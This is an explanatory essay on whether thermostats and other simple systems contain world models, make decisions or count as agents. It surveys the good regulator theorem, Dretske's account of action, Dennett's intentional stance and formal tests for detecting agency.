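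Suppose you can set the cells in one corner of a grid that measures 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. The corner measures 10²⁰ by 10²⁰, or one part in 10²⁰ of the area, and the remaining cells are set at random. You want the whole grid to look like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps. You could try to build an AI in the corner that senses its surroundings, makes plans and works outwards. The essay that introduced the puzzle proposed that any small pattern with such far-reaching control must work this way, through perception, cognition and action that we would recognise as AI-like.

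A commenter disagreed, arguing that the random cells should soon settle into debris, a scattering of small stable or repeating patterns that is statistically much the same everywhere. Finding a way to clear the debris might take great intelligence, but the same strategy would then work across the whole grid. The designer could hard-code it into the pattern in the corner, which would carry it out without doing any search itself. Nobody has shown that such clearing works, although by the end of 2021 experiments by Life enthusiasts had made it look much more likely.

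The commenter has the stronger argument, at least for a grid whose rules the designer knows, because a fixed procedure can replace a planner when someone can foresee the situations it will meet. Another commenter sensibly suggested that the task would call for an AI if the pattern also had to learn the rules of its world. That leaves the question of how much a system must contain to cope with situations nobody foresaw.

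### Does a thermostat contain a model?

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby seemed to answer this in a 1970 paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If that is true, a thermostat that keeps a room comfortable must be a model of the room, and the claim that thermostats have no model is false.

The theorem is narrower than the title. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it, any regulator that is as simple as possible among the optimal ones must be a homomorphic image of the system it regulates. "Optimal" here means that the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, which measures how varied they are and is zero if the outcome is always the same. A homomorphic image is a simplified copy, in which one state may stand for several states of the original.

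A regulator's model can be very simple. Suppose a room is either cold or warm, and its heating is either on or off. Heating the room when it is cold and leaving it alone when it is warm makes it comfortable every time, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. The regulator's model only pairs "cold" with "on" and "warm" with "off", so its two states mirror the room's. A low-entropy outcome doesn't have to be pleasant, since a regulator that always made the room freezing would also score zero.

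*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that Conant and Ashby did not prove what their title claims, because the theorem leaves out regulators that are more complicated than they need to be. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the theorem more strongly, arguing that Conant and Ashby showed only that, under several strong assumptions, the regulator must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always responds to a given state in the same way. The response could be the same for every state. If the room were comfortable in all weather with the heating off, the simplest good regulator would do nothing, and it would count as a model of the room.

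People on LessWrong have argued over whether a thermostat contains a model. One could not match its parts to Conant and Ashby's terms and thought it obviously had no model. Another replied that the model is implicit in the whole arrangement. On this view, the thermostat "knows" that heating is the right response to a low reading because engineers did the modelling beforehand and built their conclusions into it, much as evolution built the gene networks of an amoeba.

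The first person agreed about the engineers but not about the thermostat. The engineers can tell us what the heating will do to the room. The thermostat only compares a temperature with a dial setting and makes no prediction. We can find out whether a more complicated device, such as an automatic anti-aircraft gun, contains a model by examining how it works. Some controllers calculate with a model of what they control, but the common PID controller has no such model. It adds up three weighted numbers: the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. With those three numbers as inputs, it is a single unit with no hidden layer.

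The disagreement is partly about what "world model" means. The thermostat's weight of −1 suits a world in which heating warms rooms, so someone who knew that the thermostat worked well could infer something about heaters from it. A locksmith can likewise learn about a lock from its key, but the key doesn't represent what will happen when it turns. Specialists also use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies it to things ranging from learned simulators to video generators, and adds that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

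### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues tried to repair the good regulator theorem by changing what "model" means. In their version, an observer attributes beliefs to a system, and these beliefs must change as a careful reasoner's would.

For example, the thermostat with two switching temperatures turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off at 21 or above. Suppose that between readings the room warms by at most one degree when the heating is on, and cools by at most one degree when it is off. If the room starts in the right range, it always stays between 18 and 22 degrees, and more precisely between 18 and 21 when the heating is on and between 19 and 22 when it is off.

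An observer can treat those two ranges as beliefs. While the heating is on, the belief is that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees. When a reading of 21 or more arrives, the heating goes off and the belief changes to "between 19 and 22". Someone who knew how the room behaves, the last belief, the last action and the new reading could accept the new belief as true. Remembering the reading itself would be more exact, but Virgo and colleagues allow a reasoner to forget unneeded details.

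They proved that if a system keeps itself and its surroundings within some set of good states, an observer can always find a consistent way to attribute beliefs to it so that it always believes its goal is satisfied. The converse also holds, so a system regulates well exactly when an observer can attribute such beliefs to it. Unlike the 1970 theorem, the result covers systems that sense only part of their surroundings. The proof is for deterministic systems that move in discrete steps.

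The theorem also covers doorstops. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always "things are in one of the acceptable states, and they will stay that way". Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose attributed beliefs would follow what the detective actually knows about the case. Most interesting systems are somewhere in between. They mention Braitenberg's vehicles as one of the examples that seemed to refute Conant and Ashby, because the vehicles manage without any apparent model. Under the new theorem, the vehicles may have models after all, but these may be close to trivial.

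This theorem is better than the old one, and it makes having a model nearly useless as a test for deciding, because even a doorstop passes. It is more useful to ask how much the attributed beliefs change with what happens. The thermostat has only a single bit, which puts it much nearer to the doorstop than to the detective. Virgo and colleagues don't offer a way to measure this, though they think there is much more to say about it.

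### When good behaviour requires a model

Richens and colleagues asked for much more from the system, and they got a model with real content. Theirs is the proof that Adlam and colleagues rely on. By a world model they mean a set of estimates of how likely each action is, in each state, to lead to each possible next state. They made these assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, the agent sees the current one completely, and it can get from any state to any other.
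- The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their results don't change over time.
- The agent accepts many different goals. Some are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then the cellar", and some can be met in either of two ways.
- For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

The theorem states that anyone who knows the policy of such an agent can work out the probabilities from it. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, then

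|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a door that opens on half of all pushes (p = 0.5) and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the true value if the agent can handle sequences of 101 subgoals, and within 0.0075 if it can handle 10,001. With only two subgoals, the limit on the error is 0.75, which is useless.

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and watch what it does, with no need to look inside it. Suppose a robot must push a sticky door 100 times and can win by betting either that the door will open at most 30 times or that it will open more than 30 times. If the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes, a competent robot takes the second bet. The experimenter then raises the number from 30 in small steps. At around 70 the robot switches to the first bet, which reveals the probability.

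The proof gives no information about agents that handle only one subgoal, and Richens and colleagues showed that this is not just a weakness of the method. They considered short-sighted agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after the first action, and constructed one that behaves perfectly whatever the probabilities are. The probabilities therefore can't be inferred from its policy, and such an agent has no need to learn a world model. A thermostat is at best an agent of this kind, because it responds to the present reading and never has to do one thing now to do another later.

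In a test with a randomly generated world of 20 states and five actions, the recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), makes the same claim for agents that can't see their whole environment.

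This strongly supports the idea that a flexible agent must have absorbed a lot of information about its world. It explains why a unit with a few weights can't be a general agent in a complicated environment, since it can't store that much information. But it doesn't distinguish a planner from a lookup table. The proof uses only the policy and holds for any internal design, so a huge lookup table with the same policy would "contain" exactly the same world model. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it. Finding out whether a system uses a model requires examining how it works inside.

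### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked inside a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small board with walls. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had three layers of units with memory and ran through them three times before each move. It learned by reinforcement over 250 million moves, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure.

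Earlier work had found that networks of this type play as though they plan ahead. For example, they solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute. But Bush and colleagues pointed out that complicated learned habits might produce the same behaviour. To count as planning, they required a network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

The researchers looked for plans by training simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the activity of the hidden units. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and which way it would go. The basic probe took as input only the 32 numbers that a layer held for that square, and it was itself a network with no hidden layer, so it could compute very little on its own. These probes did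 far better than similar ones trained on the picture of the board, so the information about future moves was already in the hidden units in an easily readable form.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They could also watch the paths develop. In one example, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. It extended several paths at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, which resembled a known kind of search algorithm.

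The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples like these and is weaker than the evidence that the plans exist. Information about future moves could also be a by-product that doesn't affect what the network does. Bush and colleagues tested this possibility by changing the activity that represented a plan. This could make the network form a different plan, which it then carried out.

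This is a good reason to think that trained hidden layers can hold plans and use them, at least when the network also has memory and time to run through its layers repeatedly. It also suggests how to tell apart two systems that behave alike. In principle, a lookup table with a row for every history of the game could reproduce all the network's moves. But the table would have no arrows to change. Altering one row would change one move, and the next move would come from another, unaltered row, whereas one change to a plan in the network can redirect a whole series of moves towards a different target.

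## Is the decision the system's own or its maker's?

A thermostat compares no options, but the engineer who designed it probably compared several before choosing its rule. Perhaps its switching is a decision made by the engineer.

This view came up in a LessWrong discussion of Newcomb's problem. One commenter held that whether something is a decision depends on the causal chain behind it, in particular whether that chain includes modelling the problem and considering values. Someone else asked about a programmable thermostat that turns the heat on below 72 degrees Fahrenheit. The commenter replied that the engineer had modelled the problem and that the thermostat's gauge only physically embodied the engineer's model.

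The questioner then inferred that the switching is a decision, because the chain behind it includes modelling, but that the decision is the designer's. The user shares in it too, having supplied the values by setting the dial. On this view, the designer and user decide together, perhaps with other people. The questioner found this an odd way to talk, but not odd enough to rule the view out.

This division fits the thermostat's arithmetic well, since the engineer chose w = −1 and the user chose b = 20. But when the heating comes on at four in the morning, the user is asleep and the engineer may be dead. It seems more natural to say that they decided on a rule, which the thermostat then carries out. Similarly, someone who sets up a standing order for the rent decides once to pay it every month, and nobody has to decide again when each payment is due.

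The decision-maker is harder to identify when nobody chose the rule. In the loan unit, one missed payment counts as much as 500 euros of monthly income. If a learning procedure had set those weights from ten thousand old loans, no engineer would have chosen that ratio. The lender would still have decided to use the unit, but it would have decided to refuse a particular applicant only in a weak sense.

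### Dretske's condition

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning could make behaviour a system's own. In *Machines, plants and animals* (1999), he asks where agency comes from. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes the paper's main requirement: "The thinking must explain the doing." A system that has thoughts and also moves about is not an agent unless its thoughts explain its movements.

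Dretske was responding to a puzzle about what reasons explain. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates it with a person raising an arm to turn on a computer. Nerves and muscles presumably explain why the arm moved, so what is left for the person's desires and intentions to explain?

Dretske answers by distinguishing a triggering cause from a structuring cause. *The Nature of Consciousness*, an informal summary of his theory, uses a thermostat as its example. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, which explains why the furnace comes on now. The thermostat's design is the structuring cause, which explains why cold turns on a furnace instead of ringing a bell. In a person, nerve signals trigger the movement, but the meaning of a thought may help explain how the nerves came to be connected that way.

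Meaning doesn't always explain what a meaningful thing does. A cookery book can prop a window open, but a dictionary of the same size would work as well. Dretske therefore needed conditions under which an inner state causes a movement because of what it means. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets them out:

1. Some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its surroundings.
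2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

An output is then an action if the state causes it through the connection that learning established.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird tries some pellets, likes them, and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. If the state had been correlated with gravel instead, pecking would not have been rewarded and the bird would not have learned to peck in response to it. The state's correlation with red pellets therefore helps to explain the pecking, and Dretske would say that the bird acts on the thought that there are red pellets in front of it.

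The thermostat meets only the first condition. The bend in its metal strip correlates with the temperature, but an engineer connected the bend to the switch. The correlation helps explain that connection only because the engineer knew about it. The engineer did the thinking that explains the switching, which is a more exact version of the LessWrong commenter's view.

Dretske also discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Botanists had written that it does this "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske objected that the plants would change colour whether or not any pollinators came. Pollinators may well have affected which of the plant's ancestors left descendants, but their absence this summer won't alter the connection that this plant inherited. A bird, by contrast, can stop pecking at pellets that have turned bitter. (Outcome devaluation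 tests for this kind of sensitivity within one lifetime.)

A network with no hidden layer can meet all three conditions. For example, a robot bird could have a red detector and a blue detector, both connected to one threshold unit that controls pecking. The weights start at 0 and the bias is −0.5, so at first the robot pecks only occasionally, at random. Red pellets recharge its battery and blue ones drain it. After each peck, the robot adds 1 to the active detector's weight if the battery gained charge and subtracts 1 if it lost charge.

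One random peck at a red pellet raises the red weight to 1. The next red pellet produces a sum of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the robot pecks at it. A random peck at a blue pellet lowers the blue weight to −1, so the next blue pellet produces a sum of −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The robot now pecks at red pellets and leaves blue ones alone, apart from its random pecks. It learned this because its detectors were correlated with the colours of the pellets.

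Suppose an engineer copies the trained robot's finished weights into a second robot, and both robots stop learning. They are identical inside and behave identically, but on Dretske's account only the trained one acts. No inspection of the robots could reveal which one was trained, whereas one could find the difference in Block's talking machine by opening it up.

Philosophers raise the same difficulty with "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that swampman would not immediately be an agent, because he has learned nothing. This is hard to believe, because swampman could ask for directions out of the swamp, compare two routes and take the shorter one.

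### Learning where an action leads

Butlin objects instead that too many systems meet Dretske's conditions. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. After each training picture, a procedure compares its output with the correct label and adjusts its weights. Patterns of activity correlated with pandas come to produce the output "panda", so AlexNet meets all three conditions. But it doesn't pursue a goal, and having a function doesn't make it an agent any more than it makes the heart one.

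Butlin therefore requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value, which is what an output contributes to later success. AlexNet can't learn this because the labels it assigns don't affect which picture comes next. The robot bird would presumably fail too, if its pecks don't affect which pellet it meets next.

Reinforcement learning can meet this stricter requirement. A common method, Q-learning, stores an estimate for each action in each situation, known as its Q-value, of how much reward will follow in total. After every action, it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

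reward + γ × (best Q-value in the new situation) − (old Q-value)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot starts each trial in a hall. If it goes left, it gets a reward of 1 and the trial ends. If it goes right, it gets no reward but reaches a pantry, where pressing a button earns 10 and ends the trial. All its Q-values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the robot corrects the whole error each time. The first time it goes right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the Q-value of going right stays at 0. It then presses the button, and the Q-value of pressing becomes 10. The next time it goes right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the Q-value of going right becomes 9. The Q-value of going left is at most 1, so the robot learns to pass up the immediate reward.

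This robot needs no hidden layer. Its network can have one input for the hall, another for the pantry, and one output for each action, with the Q-values as weights. A single-layer network can therefore be an agent in Butlin's sense. This network is also a lookup table, because it has one input per situation, so its present structure can't be what makes it an agent.

On the other hand, Butlin denies agency to a planner that works out its actions from a model its programmer supplied, because it has learned nothing. That excludes a choice machine with a ready-made model, even if it can work out which way to turn when told that the food has moved. The robot in the hall, by contrast, would need more trials to discover that the button had moved. Butlin may be right about where goals come from, but whether a system decides seems to depend more on what it can do at the fork than on how it gained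 that ability.

### Changing what an action does

The test in *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, concerns what a system would do if its actions had different effects, not how it came to behave as it does. Formally, the test is an experiment on a causal diagram.

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. The diagram has one node for the mouse's direction, one for where it ends up and one for whether it gets the cheese, with arrows in that order:

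direction → position → cheese

Kenton and colleagues then add a "mechanism node" for each of these variables, which represents how the variable is set. The mechanism for direction is the mouse's rule for choosing. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is how likely the cheese is to be on each side. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed, and checks whether the mouse's rule changes. The mouse must be able to find out about the change, for instance over many trials.

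If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7

If it heads left, its chance is 0.3. The same calculation gives the best direction after each change:

| Chance of ending up where it heads | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it heads left | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Right |
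| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Right |

A mouse that adapts will change direction if either the ice or the cheese changes, so the diagram gets an arrow from each of those mechanisms to the mouse's rule.

To find out why the rule changes, the experimenter next ensures that the mouse's direction has no effect on where it ends up. If the mouse now ignores news about the cheese, it had been changing its rule to affect where it ended up, and the method labels the direction a decision. If the mouse still switches sides whenever the cheese moves, the cheese is influencing its rule in some other way.

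A similar cut separates goals from means. If the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means of getting cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects to cut, and the mouse's rule still responds to it, so the method labels it the goal.

The distinction also shows that the reflex robot at the fork, which turns left when J − M − 0.5 is above zero, only seems to adapt. It turns right when a message reports that the food has moved there. If builders rearranged the corridors so that both turns led to the same room, the robot would still turn right when it got the message, although the turn would no longer make any difference. A choice machine that knew about the change would score both turns equally and could keep to its usual one.

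A designer could also add an input for news about the corridors, but the formal test covers every possible change in how one variable depends on another. A single threshold unit with one yes-or-no input for the ice and one for the cheese already can't choose correctly in all four of the mouse's cases, because the best direction depends on whether the two inputs match (the reverse of exclusive-or). A single-layer network could still adapt if it kept learning, by storing an estimate for each direction and correcting it over repeated trials. A lack of hidden units therefore doesn't by itself rule out agency in this sense.

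A finished thermostat fails the test, as the one with crossed wires did. But if its designers had known that the heating signal would cool the room, they would probably have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that the thermostat and the process that created it are an agent together. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy, whose weights are frozen, generally doesn't. Butlin disagrees about frozen systems, arguing that their outputs still result from the right kind of learning.

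The verdict on the thermostat and its designers supports the LessWrong view, but we learn very little about the thermostat from it. A rock that blocks a pipe by chance also fails the test, but if a plumber had chosen the rock, the two together would pass, because the plumber would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe. The same is true of any tool someone chose for a purpose. Including the creation process helps identify what a system is likely to promote, which is why Kenton and colleagues recommend it for detecting goal-directed behaviour, but the people who design or choose the system do all the adapting.

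The method has limits even as an experiment. The proof that it draws the correct diagram assumes that agents always choose the best option and break ties the same way, which no real mouse does. The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes.

### If evolution designed us

Evolution gave people the knee-jerk reflex, and it probably shaped how they compare options too. If the thermostat's switching is really the engineer's decision, are human decisions really evolution's? Butlin reports that Dennett raised a related objection to Dretske, asking why learning should establish the connection between an inner state and an action when evolution or design could also do so.

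Dennett also made the point with a story about someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and sleeps in a capsule until 2401, inside a robot that has to protect it. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, because nobody can foresee four centuries of events. Dennett argued that if the robot has no purposes except the sleeper's, then people have no purposes of their own either, because human bodies carry and protect genes in much the same way. He concluded that people have no special, original kind of purpose that machines lack.

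A defender of the view that the decision is the designer's can agree that people don't decide when they act by reflex. The LessWrong commenter had already compared the thermostat with hunger, which people feel without deciding to. The objection is serious only if it also implies that people don't decide when they compare options.

One reply is that evolution is not an agent that could make the decision. The thermostat's engineer considered alternatives, so the decision can be the engineer's. Natural selection only left some organisms with more descendants than others. Bauer quotes William James, who held that survival counts as a goal only for an onlooker. Bauer himself argues that parts of living things literally have functions, but this doesn't mean that evolution decides. A heart can have the function of pumping blood even if nobody considered an alternative to hearts.

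This reply doesn't fully answer Dennett, because his robot does have a designer and still seems to make its own plans. A better reply is based on how much the designer has already worked out. The engineer settled what the thermostat will do at every temperature before it left the factory. Evolution gave people the means to learn and compare, but it didn't settle which of two jobs someone should take. Butlin mentions a similar idea from Russell and Norvig, that a system is autonomous to the degree that it doesn't depend on its designer's knowledge.

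On this criterion, a decision belongs to the person or machine that worked out the response to the situation. A system can do this itself even if someone designed it. Programmers who lose to their own chess program did not choose its winning move, because they could not have found it.

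## Does the answer depend on who is describing the system?

Programmers who lose to their own chess program may explain a move by saying the program wanted an open line to the king. Such wants are hard to point to in the program's code, and Dennett thought it a mistake to look for them there. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance is a good way to predict its behavior.

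### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett introduced the idea in his 1971 paper *Intentional Systems*. From the physical stance, people predict what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature, as when they expect a branch to break under snow. From the design stance, they assume the object will work as designed, so they expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, they work out what the object ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will act rationally. A chess computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to predict its moves from the physical stance, but only that stance can predict a malfunction.

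The philosopher Jonathan Bennett takes the intentional stance towards a thermostat in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. In his description, the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees Fahrenheit, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm the room.

Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain a description in terms of goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains why by comparing it with a stone. Someone who says that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" still has to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the path directly. For a thermostat, a rule and a goal predict the same behaviour, as Sotala noted, and are about equally short. This puts the thermostat at the lower edge of the systems that can be described by a goal.

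Bennett wanted a stricter test, which he called the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and a physiologist who studied only the mechanisms would probably find nothing that all these activities share and the animal's other activities lack. They belong together because they share the goal of getting food. A thermostat fails this test because a single mechanism explains everything it does.

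Dennett also pointed out that very little ties a thermostat's supposed beliefs to temperature. If someone connected the same switch to a pump and a float in a water tank, its supposed belief "too cold" would become "too empty" without any change inside the device. A system with more senses and more ways of acting would fit far fewer situations, so an observer would have less freedom in saying what its states are about.

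### Is agency only a convenience?

Stephen Stich's essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes Dennett as saying that whether something is an intentional system is "settled pragmatically", without asking whether it really has beliefs. This seems to make agency depend on the person predicting. A child who has never seen inside a thermostat may need to think of it as wanting warmth, whereas an engineer doesn't. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a human body wouldn't need the intentional stance, so if agency does depend on the predictor, people might not be agents to them.

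Dennett (1991) replied in *Real Patterns* that usefulness can depend on something real. He used pictures made of dots, some showing a regular pattern with a few dots out of place. Suppose a picture has 900 dots, each black or white. Listing them all takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of stripes with nine wrong dots, a short instruction can describe the stripes, and giving the positions of the nine exceptions takes another 90 bits, 10 for each. On Dennett's account, the stripes are a real pattern because such a shorter description exists, even if nobody has found it.

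He also used Conway's Game of Life, where a five-cell pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps if nothing gets in its way. Someone who notices this can predict where the glider will be without working out every cell. A being that worked out every cell would also get the right answer, but it could fail to notice the gliders. The Martians could likewise predict each movement of a woman on her way to the airport and miss that she would have taken the train if her taxi had not come.

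This answers the Martian objection fairly well. However, Dennett accepted that two observers can find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that there may be no fact about which is correct. Observers can therefore choose different descriptions depending on how much error they will tolerate, but the error in each description is the same whoever uses it.

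*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum essay on Dennett's work, therefore recommends treating agency in AI systems as a matter of degree instead of arguing about whether they will "be agents". Dennett's own writing gives little help with measuring that degree.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation. Their observer compares two families of hypotheses about a system. A "device" hypothesis directly states which output follows which inputs. An "agent" hypothesis states a goal and predicts that the system will mostly take the best actions for reaching it. Each family gives some probability to what the system actually did. If G is the probability from the agent family and D is the one from the device family, and the observer starts with no preference, then

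probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D)

They tested this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and to its last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, there were 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible tables of reactions. Each agent had the goal of reaching one of the four balloons and could work out the shortest route.

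Suppose the triangle walks ten steps along a corridor towards the red balloon, and each step is the single best move for that goal. The observer doesn't know at first how often an agent makes mistakes, so the agent hypothesis gives the first good move a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and so on. The product of these ten probabilities is 1/11. Red is one of four equally likely goals, so the agent family gives the walk a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44.

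The device family has to learn what the triangle does when it has just moved right and the next cell is empty. It gives the first move to the right a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and so on, and the product of these probabilities is 1/286. The triangle therefore has at least an 87 per cent probability of being an agent. But a ball that rolled down the corridor to the balloon would get the same result, because this device family has no short way to express "keep going".

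The triangle's actual paths were more varied. Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under one family, so lower scores are better, and a score lower by 1 means the path was about 2.7 times as probable under that family.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
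| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for the magenta balloon, then switched to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The straight walk to the magenta balloon was about 940 times as probable under the agent family as under the device family. The long route to the blue balloon also favoured the agent family, even though it took almost twice as many steps as necessary, because the balloon was hard to reach. For the random path, guessing one of four moves each time would have scored 138.6, better than either family. The observer still assigned a 92 per cent probability to the triangle being a device, because it had only two families to choose from.

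Some verdicts depended heavily on which explanations the observer considered. When the triangle changed its target, the agent family won only because Orseau and colleagues had allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Without that option, the agent family scored 92.1 and the device family won easily. None of the agents considered had the goal of avoiding walls, though one might say that the wall-following triangle wanted to avoid them. Orseau and colleagues think the impression of agency fades anyway once someone states the simple rule that produces the behaviour.

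A broader set of hypotheses doesn't remove the need for such choices. One option is to treat every possible program as a device and halve its weight for each extra bit of length. But some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so the device family includes all the agents. The agent description can then beat the device description only by a limited factor, which depends on the length of the planner. Penalising slow programs lowers the weight of planners in the device family but not in the agent family, so everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on long descriptions of goals.

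Their most important example of a system with no inner deliberation is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. This network maps a board position directly to a move and plays well even without the search that the full program adds. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of weights, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short. There can therefore be strong reason to take the intentional stance toward a purely reactive system.

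AlphaGo's network has many hidden layers, but the argument doesn't depend on them. The linear policy that made a simulated humanoid run has thousands of weights and no hidden layer, and "it is trying to move forward without falling" is a much shorter description than a list of those weights. The shorter description may still predict poorly. An observer who believed it would expect a runner that had been knocked over to try to get up, but the linear policies that Rajeswaran and colleagues trained from a narrow range of starting positions couldn't do that. The observer would have to test how the runner responds to pushes before crediting the network with the goal.

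A lookup table that made the triangle's moves would get the triangle's score, so this test can't tell whether a system compares options.

### Four conditions and a choice of frame

Other researchers want agency to be a property of the system itself. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set three conditions. An agent must be an individual, distinct from its surroundings. It must be an active source of its interactions with them, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. And it must regulate this activity according to norms, so that things can go well or badly for it.

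"Defining Agency" defines an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. Even minimal models of protocells, simple chemical precursors of living cells, can qualify. A non-living system could also qualify if it had this kind of organisation.

A thermostat fits this definition poorly, because nothing it does keeps it in existence. If the house freezes, the people in it suffer, but the thermostat keeps working. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) later described agents as having their own form of causality, in which norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria. A thermostat's setting of 20 degrees looks more like an equilibrium than a goal, although it looks like a goal to the person who chose it.

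In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or just something people ascribe to them. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) come close to the second answer in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from the 2009 conditions but split the last one in two, so that an agent needs a boundary, its own actions, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to what it senses. They argue that checking any of these requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine, and they call a set of such choices a reference frame.

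The system's boundary is the easiest case. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick in a person's hand, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. Likewise, one can draw the boundary around the thermostat alone or around the thermostat and the heater. Abel and colleagues note that the boundary of a neural network that learns to act could enclose all its layers or only the last few. The choice affects whether a system has a hidden layer. In Antikythera's banana detector, a boundary around the output units encloses a single-layer network whose inputs come from other units, while a wider boundary encloses a deep network.

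It is also hard to say where an action starts. A wall hit by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its own fall, whereas a bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats. In causal diagrams like those Kenton and colleagues use, the answer can change with the choice of variables. One could say that the thermostat turns on the heating, or that the cold air does.

Goals are even easier to attribute to a system. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which could be described as wanting 20 degrees. A rock could be described as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, if every outcome is worth zero, every action is equally good, so any behaviour is the best way to pursue that "goal". An observer therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

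Whether the thermostat adapts depends on what counts as a change. Its output changes with the temperature, so it adapts if any change in output counts. It doesn't adapt if its response to a given temperature has to change, because it always gives the same output at the same temperature.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical. They offer no mathematical definition of a frame, no formal proof, and no settled way to choose between frames, though they mention predictive power as a candidate. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency depends on a frame, it is a property of a perspective and not of a system, so it could no longer be an objective feature of anything.

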